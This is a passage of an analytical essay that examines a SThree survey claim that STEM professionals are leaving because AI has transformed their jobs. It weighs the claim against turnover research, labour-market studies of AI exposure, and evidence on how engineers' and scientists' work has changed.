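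The evidence from the wider job market favours the sceptics so far. US layoffs are near a historic low, so AI has not caused enough of them to raise the total noticeably. Hiring has fallen faster in London than in any other major city, but *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* (Koopman, 2026) reported that LinkedIn's UK head said AI was not the main cause of the fall in UK hiring. That remark was about hiring rather than layoffs, and LinkedIn is not neutral, because it earns money from recruitment and sells AI tools for it.

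Even with a low layoff rate, the people SThree's respondents saw leaving may have been dismissed. If each respondent has 20 colleagues, the 16% implies that at least 0.9% of STEM professionals left because AI changed their work. Suppose employers dismiss 5% of STEM professionals a year, well below the general US rate of about 1% a month. Dismissals alone could then account for the 16%, even if AI had changed the work in fewer than one in five of them.

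### Fitting AI-related resignations into a low total

The same arithmetic works for resignations. If 10% of STEM professionals resign in a year, and 0.9% of all STEM professionals resign because AI has transformed their work, AI accounts for about one resignation in eleven. At the US information industry's yearly quits rate of 13%, the share would be about one in fifteen. SThree's 16% is therefore consistent with the low quits rate and doesn't require a wave of resignations.

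The survey is harder to reconcile with low resignations if teams are smaller. If each respondent could observe only five colleagues, at least 3.4% of STEM professionals would have left because AI changed their work. That is about a third of all resignations if 10% resign in a year. For total resignations to have stayed low, departures for other reasons would have to have fallen sharply. This could happen in a weak job market, where people might stop leaving for better pay but still leave a job they have come to hate.

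Resignations over AI could rise from zero to the level in SThree's survey, or double from there, and official statistics would probably not show it. SThree's leaver rate of 0.9% a year is less than 0.08 percentage points a month. The monthly quits rate in the information sector must change by about 0.6 points before the Bureau of Labor Statistics can be reasonably confident that the change is real.

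## Whether AI was the reason they left

Someone who chose to resign may still have left for reasons unrelated to AI. SThree's conclusion is right about a particular leaver only if that person would have stayed had AI not changed their work. Everyone leaves every job eventually, so "stayed" needs a time limit, and the natural one is the twelve months the survey asked about. The comparison changes only the person's own work, so AI still exists and other companies still pay well for people who understand it.

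### Cases that test the definition

An AI company offers an engineer double pay, and the engineer accepts. The departure would not have happened without the AI boom, but it counts only if the engineer would have turned the offer down had the old job stayed the same. People can receive such offers without looking for them, and Lee, Gerhart and colleagues (2008) stressed in *Understanding voluntary turnover* how important unsolicited offers are in explaining why people quit.

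A chemist has disliked the job for years because of low pay and a difficult manager. In January the laboratory hands the design of experiments to an AI system, and in April the chemist resigns. If the chemist would otherwise have stayed for a few more years, AI was a reason for leaving, even though the pay and the manager mattered more. If the chemist was going to resign in June anyway, AI only brought the date forward by two months, and the departure does not count as one caused by AI.

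The hardest case is a programmer who leaves after their employer introduces AI coding tools and merges two teams in the same month. If the programmer would have tolerated either change alone, both were reasons for leaving. But if either change would have been enough, the definition oddly implies that neither was the reason, because the programmer would have left over the other one anyway. A survey would do best to count such people separately. If the employer merged the teams because the tools let fewer programmers do the work, the merger is part of how AI changed the job.

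In the Adaptavist survey of knowledge workers, 54% were concerned that AI would reduce the need for their role within five years, SecurityBrief UK reported. Someone who leaves because of that concern is leaving over AI, but AI has not yet changed their work, let alone beyond recognition.

### What colleagues know about a leaver's reasons

People who left may not be sure what they would have done if their work had stayed the same. A colleague has to guess this and also why they left. The colleague might see that an AI system arrived in January and a chemist left in April, but know nothing about the chemist's pay, a sick parent or an offer from a competitor. The colleague is also thinking about AI, because it has probably changed their own work too.

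Colleagues may be wrong about why someone left, mainly because they lack information. There is little reason to expect a consistent bias towards blaming AI too rarely. Such a bias would follow if people explained their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character, as psychologists used to believe, but Bertram Malle's 2006 review of 173 studies found hardly any such difference on average.

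Employers' records can be wrong even about whether someone chose to leave, which is simpler to record than why they left. In *Mapping the decision to quit*, Morrell, Loan-Clarke and colleagues (2006) surveyed nurses who had left eight British hospital trusts. The trusts sent the questionnaire only to people whom their records listed as having left voluntarily, but ten of the 368 who replied (under 3%) had not.

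Leavers also have reasons to be tactful, since they may need a reference. In an American study from 1985, Zarandona and Camuso compared what people said in exit interviews with what they said about 18 months later. Pay was the most common reason at first, but many more people blamed their supervisors later. "The job has changed" is a similarly safe reason to give colleagues. On the other hand, someone who thinks the company's AI strategy is foolish may not say so until they have left.

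People can also give a reason because the question suggested it. When Pew Research Center asked voters after the 2008 US presidential election which issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list, but only 35% named it without one. SThree's respondents very probably chose "beyond recognition" from a list too, and many of them might not have mentioned AI if YouGov had simply asked why their colleagues left.

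A list can also miss reasons. Morrell and colleagues used fixed questions to ask nurses whether the job had clashed with their values or goals. They then read the written comments of 60 nurses whose answers showed no clash, and found signs of a clash in 41 of them. One nurse, who had left only to move house, wrote "I missed the sea" but had given the hospital top marks for compatibility with "personal goals". The nurse had apparently taken the phrase to mean goals at work.

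The reasons reported for the German leavers are also second-hand, although the dpa story in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung reads as if the leavers had given the reasons themselves. It even refers to changes in "die eigene Arbeit" (their own work).

Surveying the people who left would be better. The nurses' questionnaire asked whether the hospital could have done anything that might have made them stay, which is close to the question SThree needed. Former employees could just as easily answer "Would you still be there if AI had not changed your work?"

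### The unfolding model

Most early theories of resignation assumed that people gradually become dissatisfied, look for another job and leave when they find one. Lee and Mitchell (1994), in *An Alternative Approach*, proposed that people quit in several distinct ways, many of which begin with a "shock", a jarring event that makes someone think about leaving. The event may be good or bad and may have nothing to do with work.

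In their "unfolding model", people compare the job with their values, their goals and their plans for reaching those goals. A serious mismatch is called an "image violation". Some people also have a "script", a plan they made earlier, such as retiring if the company is ever sold. The model originally had four paths, and later versions split the last into two. The examples below are invented.

| Path | How the person comes to leave | How AI might be involved |
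|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shock sets off an existing plan, and the person leaves without looking for another job | A statistician who had always meant to retire if the company automated its reports does so |
| 2 | A shock clashes with the person's values or plans so badly that they leave at once | A medical researcher resigns when told to approve AI analyses that nobody can check |
| 3 | A shock causes a clash and then dissatisfaction, and the person finds another job | A chemist learns that AI will design the experiments and starts applying elsewhere |
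| 4a | Dissatisfaction builds without a shock, and the person leaves without looking for another job | A programmer spends more and more time reviewing AI code and one day has had enough |
| 4b | Dissatisfaction builds without a shock, and the person finds another job first | The same programmer waits for an offer |

A job that AI has radically changed fits the model easily. A chemist who chose the career to do experiments, and planned to become a senior scientist by being good at them, could lose both the goal and the plan. But the shock is not necessarily the cause in the sense defined above. An AI announcement might only prompt the chemist to look at job advertisements and discover that other employers pay more.

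Studies have given the model mixed support. *An unfolding model of voluntary employee turnover* (Lee, Mitchell and colleagues, 1996) reports interviews and surveys of nurses who had recently quit. The results generally supported the model, but several cases didn't fit. Later researchers counted how many leavers followed one of the five paths. *From Reactive to Calculated Quits* (Osiwalska, 2026) collects their results, adds a test on call centre workers in Poland and proposes an adapted version of the model.

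| People who had quit | Share fitting the original model | Share fitting the adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| US accountants | 92.6% | 83.4% |
| UK nurses | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| US military officers | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| UK construction professionals | 19.2% | 76.9% |
| Polish call centre workers | 18.1% | 87.5% |
| US IT professionals | 12.1% | 79.8% |

The original model did worst with IT professionals, the group closest to SThree's respondents. Its developers had written that discovering other paths would falsify it, so by their own standard it has failed as a complete account of how people quit.

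The adapted model drops the three paths on which people leave without an offer (1, 2 and 4a) and adds three on which they follow a plan to find a new job before quitting. Its better results are less impressive because researchers had added those paths to accommodate people who didn't fit, and a model with enough paths can classify everyone.

However, the model fits better than the low figures suggest. On paths 3 and 4b, Osiwalska excludes anyone who had a plan, but the rules Morrell and colleagues list for the nurses do not mention plans on those paths. If we ignore plans for the IT professionals too, about 72% of them fit those two paths, compared with 12% for the whole original model. Most had become dissatisfied after a clash with their values or goals and had found another job before leaving, much as the model describes.

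Shocks featured in 43% of the Polish resignations, about 44% of the nurses' and at least 57% of the IT professionals'. Holtom and Inderrieden (2006) cite a study across several industries in which a shock came immediately before more than 60% of voluntary departures. So a large minority of people, and in some groups a majority, leave without any single event that a colleague could have noticed.

Timing makes the colleague's task harder. The Polish workers took 7.2 months on average from first thinking about quitting to leaving, including 5.3 months to decide. At that pace, a chemist who left in April would have started thinking about quitting in September, before the AI system arrived in January. The workers were 160 employees of one bank's call centre recalling how they left their previous jobs, so scientists may well be quicker or slower. All of them had an offer before they quit, perhaps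 partly because the study covered only people who had found work again.

### Studies of AI and job changes

Researchers can check whether people leave more often where AI has had more effect, so they don't have to rely on people's stated reasons for leaving. Most use "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Exposure can differ from actual use, since an employer may ban a tool that could do half the work.

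The best recent American evidence on job switching weighs against SThree's conclusion. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) combined official labour statistics with measures of AI exposure and adoption. Since the arrival of large language models, job switching has fallen more among workers with high AI exposure and adoption than among others. These workers have also become noticeably more likely to change what they do within the same job, which is consistent with SThree's claim that AI is changing their work.

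Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, also found that more exposed workers move from one job to another significantly less often. Wages fell by 4.9% and starting wages by 10.8% in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 10th, with no detectable change in employment. Lower starting wages could explain why people stay, because a programmer who hates the new work would have to accept lower pay elsewhere.

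Neither result rules out the departures SThree reports. AI could push a few people out while making many more reluctant to move, and total job-switching would still fall. But anyone who claims AI is causing an exodus has to explain why the workers most exposed to it are moving less.

Other results are less clear. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which now includes data up to the first half of 2026, found signs of more churn among graduates in occupations whose exposure had increased, which fits SThree's account better. The number of workers under 30 in these occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in exposure, but their unemployment rate did not rise, so employers were probably recruiting fewer young people rather than losing more of them. The change in total employment was not statistically significant.

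InvestmentNews' *AI may be nudging some older workers into early retirement, study finds* reports that after the release of ChatGPT, departures among older Americans rose more in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as programming and accounting, than in less exposed jobs. The largest increase was in moves into unemployment. People who resign usually have another job or retirement to go to, so this looks more like dismissal than choice. The researchers said they had not proved that AI was responsible.

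All of these studies compare groups of workers who differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI. Technology companies recruited heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, so programmers would have had fewer jobs to move to even without AI. Comparing the same occupations before and after a change in AI removes the effect of fixed differences between them, but not the effect of a slump that hits the exposed occupations at the same time.

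A Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard comes closer to measuring the effect of actual AI use. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations and linked the answers to employment records. Chatbot use had spread faster than any measurable effect on the labour market. But the surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could take over long pieces of work, and the workplaces had not adopted chatbots at random.

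Links between AI use and the intention to leave are even weaker evidence. McKinsey thinks heavy users of AI are more likely to plan to quit because other employers want their skills, but people who want a new job may also learn AI to get one. McKinsey also found that employees still left mainly for familiar reasons, such as poor rewards, uninspiring leaders and a lack of career development. PwC's *Companies risk losing their most AI-savvy employees while leaving majority behind* (2026) reported that daily users of AI were more likely to trust management and feel secure, which doesn't suggest that AI had ruined their work.

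People who take jobs in generative AI also seem to move on faster. In *Can Online GenAI Discussion Serve as Bellwether for Labor Market Shifts?* (2025), the share of them who had been in a job for more than a year started 15 percentage points above that of other workers, but the gap shrank by 1.2 points a month, a rate that would close it in about 13 months. These are the engineers with attractive offers, not people escaping jobs that AI has made worse.

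An employer could run a much better test by introducing an AI system in randomly chosen teams first and comparing their resignations with those of teams still waiting for it. Suppose 10% of employees normally resign in a year and AI adds 0.9 percentage points, the smallest increase that could explain SThree's 16% figure if each respondent has 20 colleagues. Each group would then need about 18,000 employees for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few companies have that many scientists and engineers.

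Ibrahim has proposed a more practical study that would follow companies over time to see whether resignations change after the companies invest in AI. The study has no results yet. In nearly the reverse of SThree's account, Ibrahim hypothesizes that AI investment affects resignations through employee satisfaction, and is more likely to improve satisfaction in companies that rely on skilled staff.

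### Why life sciences report more departures than IT

If AI were driving people out of their jobs, we would expect the most departures where people use it most. Yet 56.8% of German respondents in life sciences reported AI-related departures, compared with 28.9% in IT.

Greater use of AI in life sciences is an unlikely explanation. In the US, 76% of employees in technology or information systems use AI at work, according to a Gallup figure cited in Click Boarding's *(A)I quit! The retention risk of getting AI adoption wrong*. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) found that digital and analytical occupations were among the most exposed to generative AI and manual or physical ones among the least. Life sciences, which here include medicine, involve plenty of both kinds of work, but a nurse or laboratory technician cannot hand as much of the job to a chatbot as a programmer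 can. Engineering doesn't fit this explanation well either, because it involves more physical work than IT but had almost the same share, at 29.6%.

Small samples don't explain the gap of 28 percentage points between life scientists and IT specialists either. If YouGov surveyed about 270 people in each field, as the German total suggests, the gap has a margin of error of about eight points. Even with only 50 life scientists and 400 IT specialists, the margin would be about 14. Careless or fraudulent respondents couldn't easily account for the gap. If genuine life scientists had answered like IT specialists, about 39% of the life sciences sample would have had to say yes regardless of the truth.

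Modest differences in team size and ordinary turnover are a more promising explanation for the gap. If everyone had ten colleagues, life scientists would have to leave over AI about 2.4 times as often as IT specialists to produce these figures. But the whole gap would also appear if life scientists had 15 colleagues and IT specialists had ten, life sciences lost people about 1.6 times as often for all reasons, and respondents in both fields blamed AI for the same proportion of departures.

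Nurses may be more likely than programmers to leave over an AI system they dislike, because they can more easily find another job. Among the British nurses Morrell and colleagues studied, 339 out of 352 had another job offer or expected one when they left. Technology workers, by contrast, have been "job hugging", or clinging to their current jobs, according to an ISACA warning that Shepherd reported.

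How new AI is to a job could also matter. Programmers have used AI tools for years, so some who hated them may have left before the survey's twelve months began. Programmers also expect their tools to change, so a new one is less likely to clash with their idea of the job. But AI in software has kept advancing, from chatbots to agents that carry out whole tasks, so IT specialists have had new reasons to leave in the past year.

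Finally, respondents in the two fields may mean different things by an AI-related departure. Revelio Labs' *AI prompts a rise in career changes* found that people moving into AI careers came most often from academia and from research and data analysis. When a biologist leaves a laboratory for a company that designs drugs with AI, colleagues will probably remember AI as the reason, whereas a programmer who moves to an AI company has only changed software jobs. Neither departure would count as AI-related if the old job had stayed the same and the person would have gone anyway.

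## What it means for AI to change a job beyond recognition

A job is transformed when its tasks change greatly but the job itself continues. A programmer whose editor suggests the rest of each line is still writing code, so the job has not been transformed. If an AI system does everything the programmer did and the employer no longer needs anyone in the post, the job has been automated, and the programmer is likely to be dismissed. In a transformed job, the programmer keeps the post but spends the day on different work, such as telling AI agents what to build and checking what they produce.

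Anthropic surveyed roughly 9,700 users of its Claude models, and about 4% believed Claude could do their whole job, according to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*. Another 14% thought it could handle between 60% and 90% of their tasks, and 33% chose 30–60%. The headline overstates these results, because about half of users put the share at 30% or more, not 50% or more.

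AI can also change which tasks belong to a job. Employers often give one person several tasks because handing work over takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives an example of three tasks in sequence, in which it is cheapest for one worker to do the first two and another to do the third. If AI takes over the first task, the first worker needs only enough skill at it to check the result, and the employer has less reason to keep the two tasks together. A chemist who used to design and run experiments might end up doing only one of the two.

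The effect also depends on which tasks AI automates. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarises an argument by the economists Autor and Thompson that automating the tasks that need least expertise makes the remaining work more demanding and better paid, but leaves fewer people doing it. They argue that automating the expert tasks lowers wages and lets employers hire more people. Either change could make a job unrecognisable, though people would have very different reasons for leaving.

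### How much change the phrase implies

SThree didn't specify how much a job had to change to be "beyond recognition". Taken literally, the phrase would apply to almost nobody, because an engineer who supervises AI agents still goes to planning meetings and is still responsible for making sure the software works. Respondents must have read the phrase as an exaggeration, and each had to decide how much change was enough.

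Consider an invented software engineer with a 40-hour week:

| Activity | Hours before agents | Hours with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 16 | 2 |
| Testing and debugging | 6 | 5 |
| Reviewing code | 4 | 12 |
| Directing agents | 0 | 7 |
| Designing software | 4 | 4 |
| Meetings | 10 | 10 |

Only 15 of the engineer's 40 weekly hours have moved to other activities, so more than 60% of the week is unchanged. But the engineer has almost stopped writing code, and someone who chose the career to write code could fairly call the job unrecognisable. A chemist who hands 15 hours of weekly paperwork to an AI system and spends the time on experiments has changed just as many hours, but would probably say that the job finally matches the one advertised.

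People probably use "beyond recognition" for changes they regret, especially when explaining why a colleague left. The 16% figure may therefore include some fairly small changes to the part of the job a colleague cared about most, and leave out large changes that people welcomed.

Speed probably matters too, because the same total change is more striking when it happens in a month than when it takes several years.

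YouGov could have avoided most of this by asking respondents what share of their working week they spend on tasks they already did two years ago.

### Software engineers

Software engineers increasingly agree on a plan with an AI system and then have one or more agents implement it, according to LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. An engineer might start the morning by describing a new feature and correcting the agent's plan for it. While that agent works, the engineer sets two others to fix bugs elsewhere, then spends the afternoon reading the agents' code and asking for changes.

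This shift began before agents were common. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second round, 82% of the 101 respondents felt they spent less time writing code, and 2% felt they spent more. Reviewing code was the only one of six tasks on which they reported spending more time on average, and the increase was small. Vella and Blincoe call the new work "supervisory engineering", which covers directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting it.

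In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. One estimated that the job had shifted by "70%+" towards reviewing and revising code. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so they were still closely involved in most of it. AI models have become much more capable since then, so the share they can fully delegate has probably grown.

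The most recent detailed evidence comes from a small survey that ran from June to September 2026, almost the same months as SThree's. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026) asked 48 people who program with AI, most of them software engineers, to rate 26 statements about programming from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for programming with AI and once for programming without it. Ratings differed most for searching documentation or forums, which averaged 4.19 without AI and 2.46 with it.

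The statement "I write large blocks of original code from scratch" scored about the same without AI (3.44) as with it (3.52). This is hard to reconcile with Vella and Blincoe's 82%, unless some respondents counted code an AI wrote for them as their own.

Daily use of agents gives a rough idea of how many engineers' jobs may have been transformed. Stack Overflow (2026), which runs a question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 37% of respondents used agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in its 2025 survey. The figure was 40% among developers. The two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, so the true rise could be smaller or larger. Some daily users give agents only minor chores, so agents had probably transformed the jobs of a large minority of developers by that spring, but not yet most.

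### Laboratory scientists and design engineers

In a laboratory, AI can take over much of the planning and analysis while leaving the manual work unchanged. Software can suggest which molecules to make, predict the shape of a protein and analyse the results of an experiment. The chemist still prepares samples and looks after the instruments, but may be following a plan the software produced. Some laboratories also connect the software to robots that run the experiments. There, the chemist mostly sets the goals and investigates results that look wrong.

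An engineer designing a metal bracket can enter its loads, material and maximum weight into software that proposes dozens of shapes. AI models trained on past simulations can also estimate in seconds how a part will behave, while a full simulation might take hours. The engineer spends less time drawing and waiting, and more time setting requirements and comparing designs. Someone still has to test the chosen design and take responsibility for it.

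It is much less clear how common these changes are in science and engineering than in software. Stack Overflow found that 28% of the academic researchers it surveyed used agents daily, but researchers who answer a programming site's survey probably write a lot of code, so the share among bench scientists is likely to be lower. None of the surveys above gives a separate figure for design engineers. A bracket still has to pass a physical test however quickly the software designed it, which limits how much of the working week AI can change.

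### The job characteristics model

Whether people enjoy a transformed job depends on what the new tasks are like. The best-known theory of this is the job characteristics model, which the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham developed in the 1970s. According to the model, people are motivated when they find their work meaningful, feel responsible for the outcome and can see how well they are doing. Five features of a job produce these feelings.

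The table pairs each one with the closest statement in the survey by Mali and colleagues, who were not trying to test the model.

| Feature | Meaning | Closest statement | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | The job uses several different skills | Stepping through code with a debugger | 3.92 | 2.69 |
| Task identity | The worker completes a whole piece of work | Losing track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
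| Task significance | The work matters to other people | Solving problems that matter to users or a project | 4.31 | 4.00 |
| Autonomy | The worker decides how to do the work | Having control over design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| Feedback | The work itself shows how well it is going | Running a program and checking that it is correct | 4.42 | 3.85 |

All five differences are unfavourable, but those for significance and feedback are small enough to be due to chance. The measure matched to skill variety is also a loose fit, since engineers who use a debugger less may be learning to direct agents instead. The fall in control over design is the clearest warning, because autonomy carries a lot of weight in the model.

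Hackman and Oldham combined the five features, each rated from 1 to 7, into a "motivating potential score":

score = (variety + identity + significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

The score averages the first three features because each can make up for a lack of the others. It then multiplies that average by autonomy and feedback, so a job with almost no autonomy scores badly however varied it is. The ratings below are invented.

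| Job | Variety | Identity | Significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer before AI | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 204 |
| Software engineer with AI | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 44 |
| Laboratory scientist before AI | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 56 |
| Laboratory scientist with AI | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 170 |

The engineer used to build whole features and choose how to design them. Now the employer requires agents to write all the code and gives the engineer a queue of fragments from several projects to approve. The software still matters as much to its users, but the engineer rarely works on a feature from start to finish and may hear about mistakes only weeks later.

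The scientist used to spend most of the week cleaning data and writing reports for a project that other people directed, and to wait weeks for an analysis. An AI system now does the routine work and returns results the same day. The laboratory lets the scientist use the time this saves to choose which results to pursue and to work on one question until they answer it.

The employers' decisions explain much of the difference. If the engineer's autonomy had stayed at 6, with the table's other changes unaltered, the score would have been 88 instead of 44. The exact numbers are not very reliable, since later studies found that adding up the five ratings predicts satisfaction about as well as Hackman and Oldham's formula.

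Research on AI at work also suggests that autonomy matters. A literature review, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, concludes that AI is more likely to motivate people who can decide how to use it than people who have to follow a rigid AI workflow. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work more satisfying when they took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome. An engineer who is accountable for an agent's code but had no say in the design meets only one of those two conditions.

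The model leaves out contact with colleagues. Mali and colleagues found that talking through technical problems with peers fell from 4.00 without AI to 3.06 with it. Fung, an engineering head at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that work on the Claude Code team had started to feel like "a lonely experience" because everyone was working with their agents so much. Anthropic introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches, both of which Fung considered successful. In earlier interviews at Anthropic, about half of the staff said collaboration in their teams had not changed.

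### Whether people enjoy working with AI

Anthropic's engineers disagreed about whether they missed writing code. One said that "spending your day prompting Claude is not very fun or fulfilling", and another, who had programmed for 25 years, called the change the end of an era. A third had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited, after realising that they had enjoyed what the code could do rather than writing it. The first two might say their jobs had changed "beyond recognition", while the third might call the same change progress.

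The employees were answering their own employer's questions about its main product, and their answers were not anonymous, so the study probably makes working with AI look better than it felt. They also had unusual freedom to choose what to delegate. On average, they said that 44% of the work they did with Claude was tasks they would not have enjoyed doing themselves.

The freedom to choose which tasks to give to AI may matter a great deal. Mali and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 481 programmers, who most wanted to hand over writing tests and documentation, the tasks they enjoyed least. They were least willing to give up building new features, which they enjoyed most. If an employer requires programmers to use an agent that can build features, they could lose the part of the job they like best.

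*Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), a field study, found that developers associated AI mainly with efficiency and a lighter workload, and much less with fulfilment. It suggests that the tools may be automating parts of the job that developers like, such as hands-on coding. Their satisfaction with AI depended largely on the quality of its output and the time it saved on repetitive work, so they could be satisfied with the tool while enjoying the job less.

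Vella and Blincoe found something similar, which they call a "productivity-experience paradox". In both rounds of their survey, 84% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. But among those who answered both times, the share who said it had worsened at least one of concentration, mental effort or the speed of feedback rose from 14% to 27% in six months. They call this "eroding developer experience", which is a little strong, since nearly three-quarters still reported no worsening on any of the three, and the only average rating that changed significantly, the one for feedback, improved.

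By the summer of 2026, loss of concentration was one of the clearest complaints. In the survey by Mali and colleagues, the statement "I enter a deep focus state where time passes unnoticed" received an average score of 4.25 for programming without AI and 3.02 for programming with it. Waiting for agents and switching between them may well be the reason. However, respondents rated programming without AI from memory, and nostalgia could have raised that score.

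The same survey suggests that experienced programmers lose more when they work with AI. Averaged across all 26 statements, with negative ones reversed, those with at least five years' experience rated programming with AI 0.64 points lower than programming without it. For those with less experience, the gap was only 0.10 points and could easily have been chance. Most of these newer programmers had spent two years or less working without AI, so they had less to miss. The larger drop among experienced programmers fits the SThree chief executive's worry that experienced people no longer find the work they signed up for. But the less experienced group had only 14 members, and nobody was asked about quitting.

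Nine other respondents had never programmed with AI, and they expected it to be much worse than users reported. Their average gap was 1.27 points, compared with 0.48 among all users. For example, they expected to write far less original code, while users reported no real difference. Some people who resign when their employer announces an AI system may be leaving a job that would have been better than they feared. Or they may be right that they would dislike it, since people who dislike the idea of AI are more likely to have avoided it.

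There is less evidence from outside software. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, a study of writers, found that giving people a passive role in the early creative stage can reduce their satisfaction and the quality of the work. The best writers may suffer most. If the same is true of scientists, a laboratory that lets AI choose the hypotheses might frustrate its best researchers first, but this is only a guess because writing and chemistry are so different.

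The best-known figure for laboratory scientists comes from a paper by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who claimed that 82% of scientists at a large company became less satisfied with their work after the company introduced an AI tool for discovering materials. In May 2025 MIT disowned the paper and said it had no confidence in the data or findings, so the figure is not evidence about scientists' satisfaction in either direction.

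### How German STEM professionals feel about AI

SThree's own survey contains some of the most favourable answers about AI. In Germany, 66.8% of respondents who used AI said their team was more productive than two years earlier, according to the dpa story in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Many had used the time they saved for strategic thinking (38.0%), extra tasks (29.4%) or training (29.0%).

Respondents also chose words to describe how they felt about AI at work:

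| Word | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Stimulating ("anregend") | 38.0% |
| Curiosity | 37.0% |
| Exciting | 32.7% |
| Pressure | 11.7% |
| Anxiety | 9.3% |

Curiosity was about three times as common as pressure and four times as common as anxiety, though no single favourable word was chosen by a majority. The words describe feelings about AI, not about the job. A biologist can be curious about a new system and still miss designing experiments. The survey may not have offered "loss" or "boredom" as options.

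The same German sample can be this positive even though 38.4% had seen colleagues leave for AI-related reasons, because many people can witness one departure and most of them may like AI. If each respondent had ten colleagues in mind and people left independently of each other, about 4.7% of German STEM professionals left for such reasons. Most of the others could plausibly find AI interesting.

YouGov surveyed people working in STEM, which excluded anyone who had retired, left the field or was out of work. People who had moved to another STEM employer could have taken part, but SThree has published nothing about respondents' own past departures. The missing leavers were probably less enthusiastic than the people who stayed, but they could not have changed the overall picture much if they made up 4.7% of the workforce. If all of them had chosen "pressure" and none "curiosity", pressure would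 have risen to about 16% and curiosity would have fallen to about 35%.

The averages could still include an unhappy group. Life scientists, who reported the most departures, may be less positive than the rest, but dpa doesn't break down feelings by field. In their own words, respondents mostly wanted training, clear rules for using AI and an early say. An early say would give them some influence over which parts of their jobs AI takes.

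## Blocked careers and heavier workloads

Engineers who enjoy working with AI may still resign because their jobs no longer lead to better ones or because they have too much work. In SThree's survey, 14% of respondents saw colleagues leave for AI-related reasons linked to reduced career progression, and 13% saw colleagues leave for AI-related reasons linked to unsustainable workloads. If each respondent had 20 colleagues, this implies that at least 0.7% of STEM professionals left over progression and 0.65% over workload, though some probably left over both.

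SThree also reported two conditions that could lead to such departures: 32% of respondents saw seniors taking on former junior work, and 37% thought technology was arriving too quickly. Respondents reported both conditions much more often than the departures. Most of those who reported either condition had not noticed a matching departure. At least 18% of all respondents see seniors doing former junior work but have seen nobody leave over progression, and at least 24% think the pace is too fast but have seen nobody leave over workload.

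### How AI could block a career

A career is blocked when a worker's chances of reaching a more senior post have become clearly worse. A graduate who can't find a first job fits that description but has no job to leave. A chemist whose laboratory has had the same head for 15 years is also blocked, though not by AI. It is less clear whether the description applies to an engineer who could be promoted on time but no longer wants to be, because the senior post now consists of checking what AI agents produce. Colleagues might well choose "reduced career progression" from a list, even though the promotion is still available.

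AI could block careers through a chain of five steps:

| Step | Effect on people already employed | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over entry-level tasks | Juniors lose tasks they were learning from | Employers need fewer beginners |
| A senior with AI completes the rest | Seniors get back work they used to hand down | Little direct effect |
| The employer hires fewer juniors | Juniors stay at the bottom for longer, but have fewer rivals | They struggle to get a first job |
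| There are fewer people to supervise | Would-be managers get less practice | None yet |
| There are fewer posts to rise into | Promotion takes longer | The field looks less attractive |

Software development is one example of how the chain could begin. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) points out that language models can do many of the tasks that employers commonly give to junior developers. A senior developer can now give a small bug to an agent instead of a junior and check the fix. When the junior leaves, the employer may see no reason to hire a replacement.

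Economists have studied that third step most, and it gives people who already have jobs little reason to leave. It may even keep them where they are, since a junior who resigns has to compete for a shrinking number of junior posts elsewhere. It mainly hurts people trying to enter the field, some of whom may give up. *My message to young people is simple* (Hale, 2026) covers a report claiming that fears about AI are keeping young people out of STEM careers.

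The last two steps could push employed people out, but only if the number of senior posts falls faster than the number of people competing for them. Suppose a company has 60 junior engineers and ten team leaders, each in charge of six juniors. A fifth of the leaders leave each year and the company promotes juniors to replace them, so a junior has a one in 30 chance of promotion. AI then lets the company manage with 54 juniors, who need only nine leaders. That year the company fills one of the two vacancies, and a junior's chance falls to one in 54. The next year it returns to one in 30, because the numbers of leaders and juniors have both fallen by a tenth.

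A deeper cut would block promotion for longer. If the company halved the number of juniors, it would need only five leaders, and it would take about three years of departures to get down from ten. But if it cut the juniors to 54 and kept all ten leaders, each junior's chance of promotion would improve to one in 27.

### Young workers on US payrolls

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

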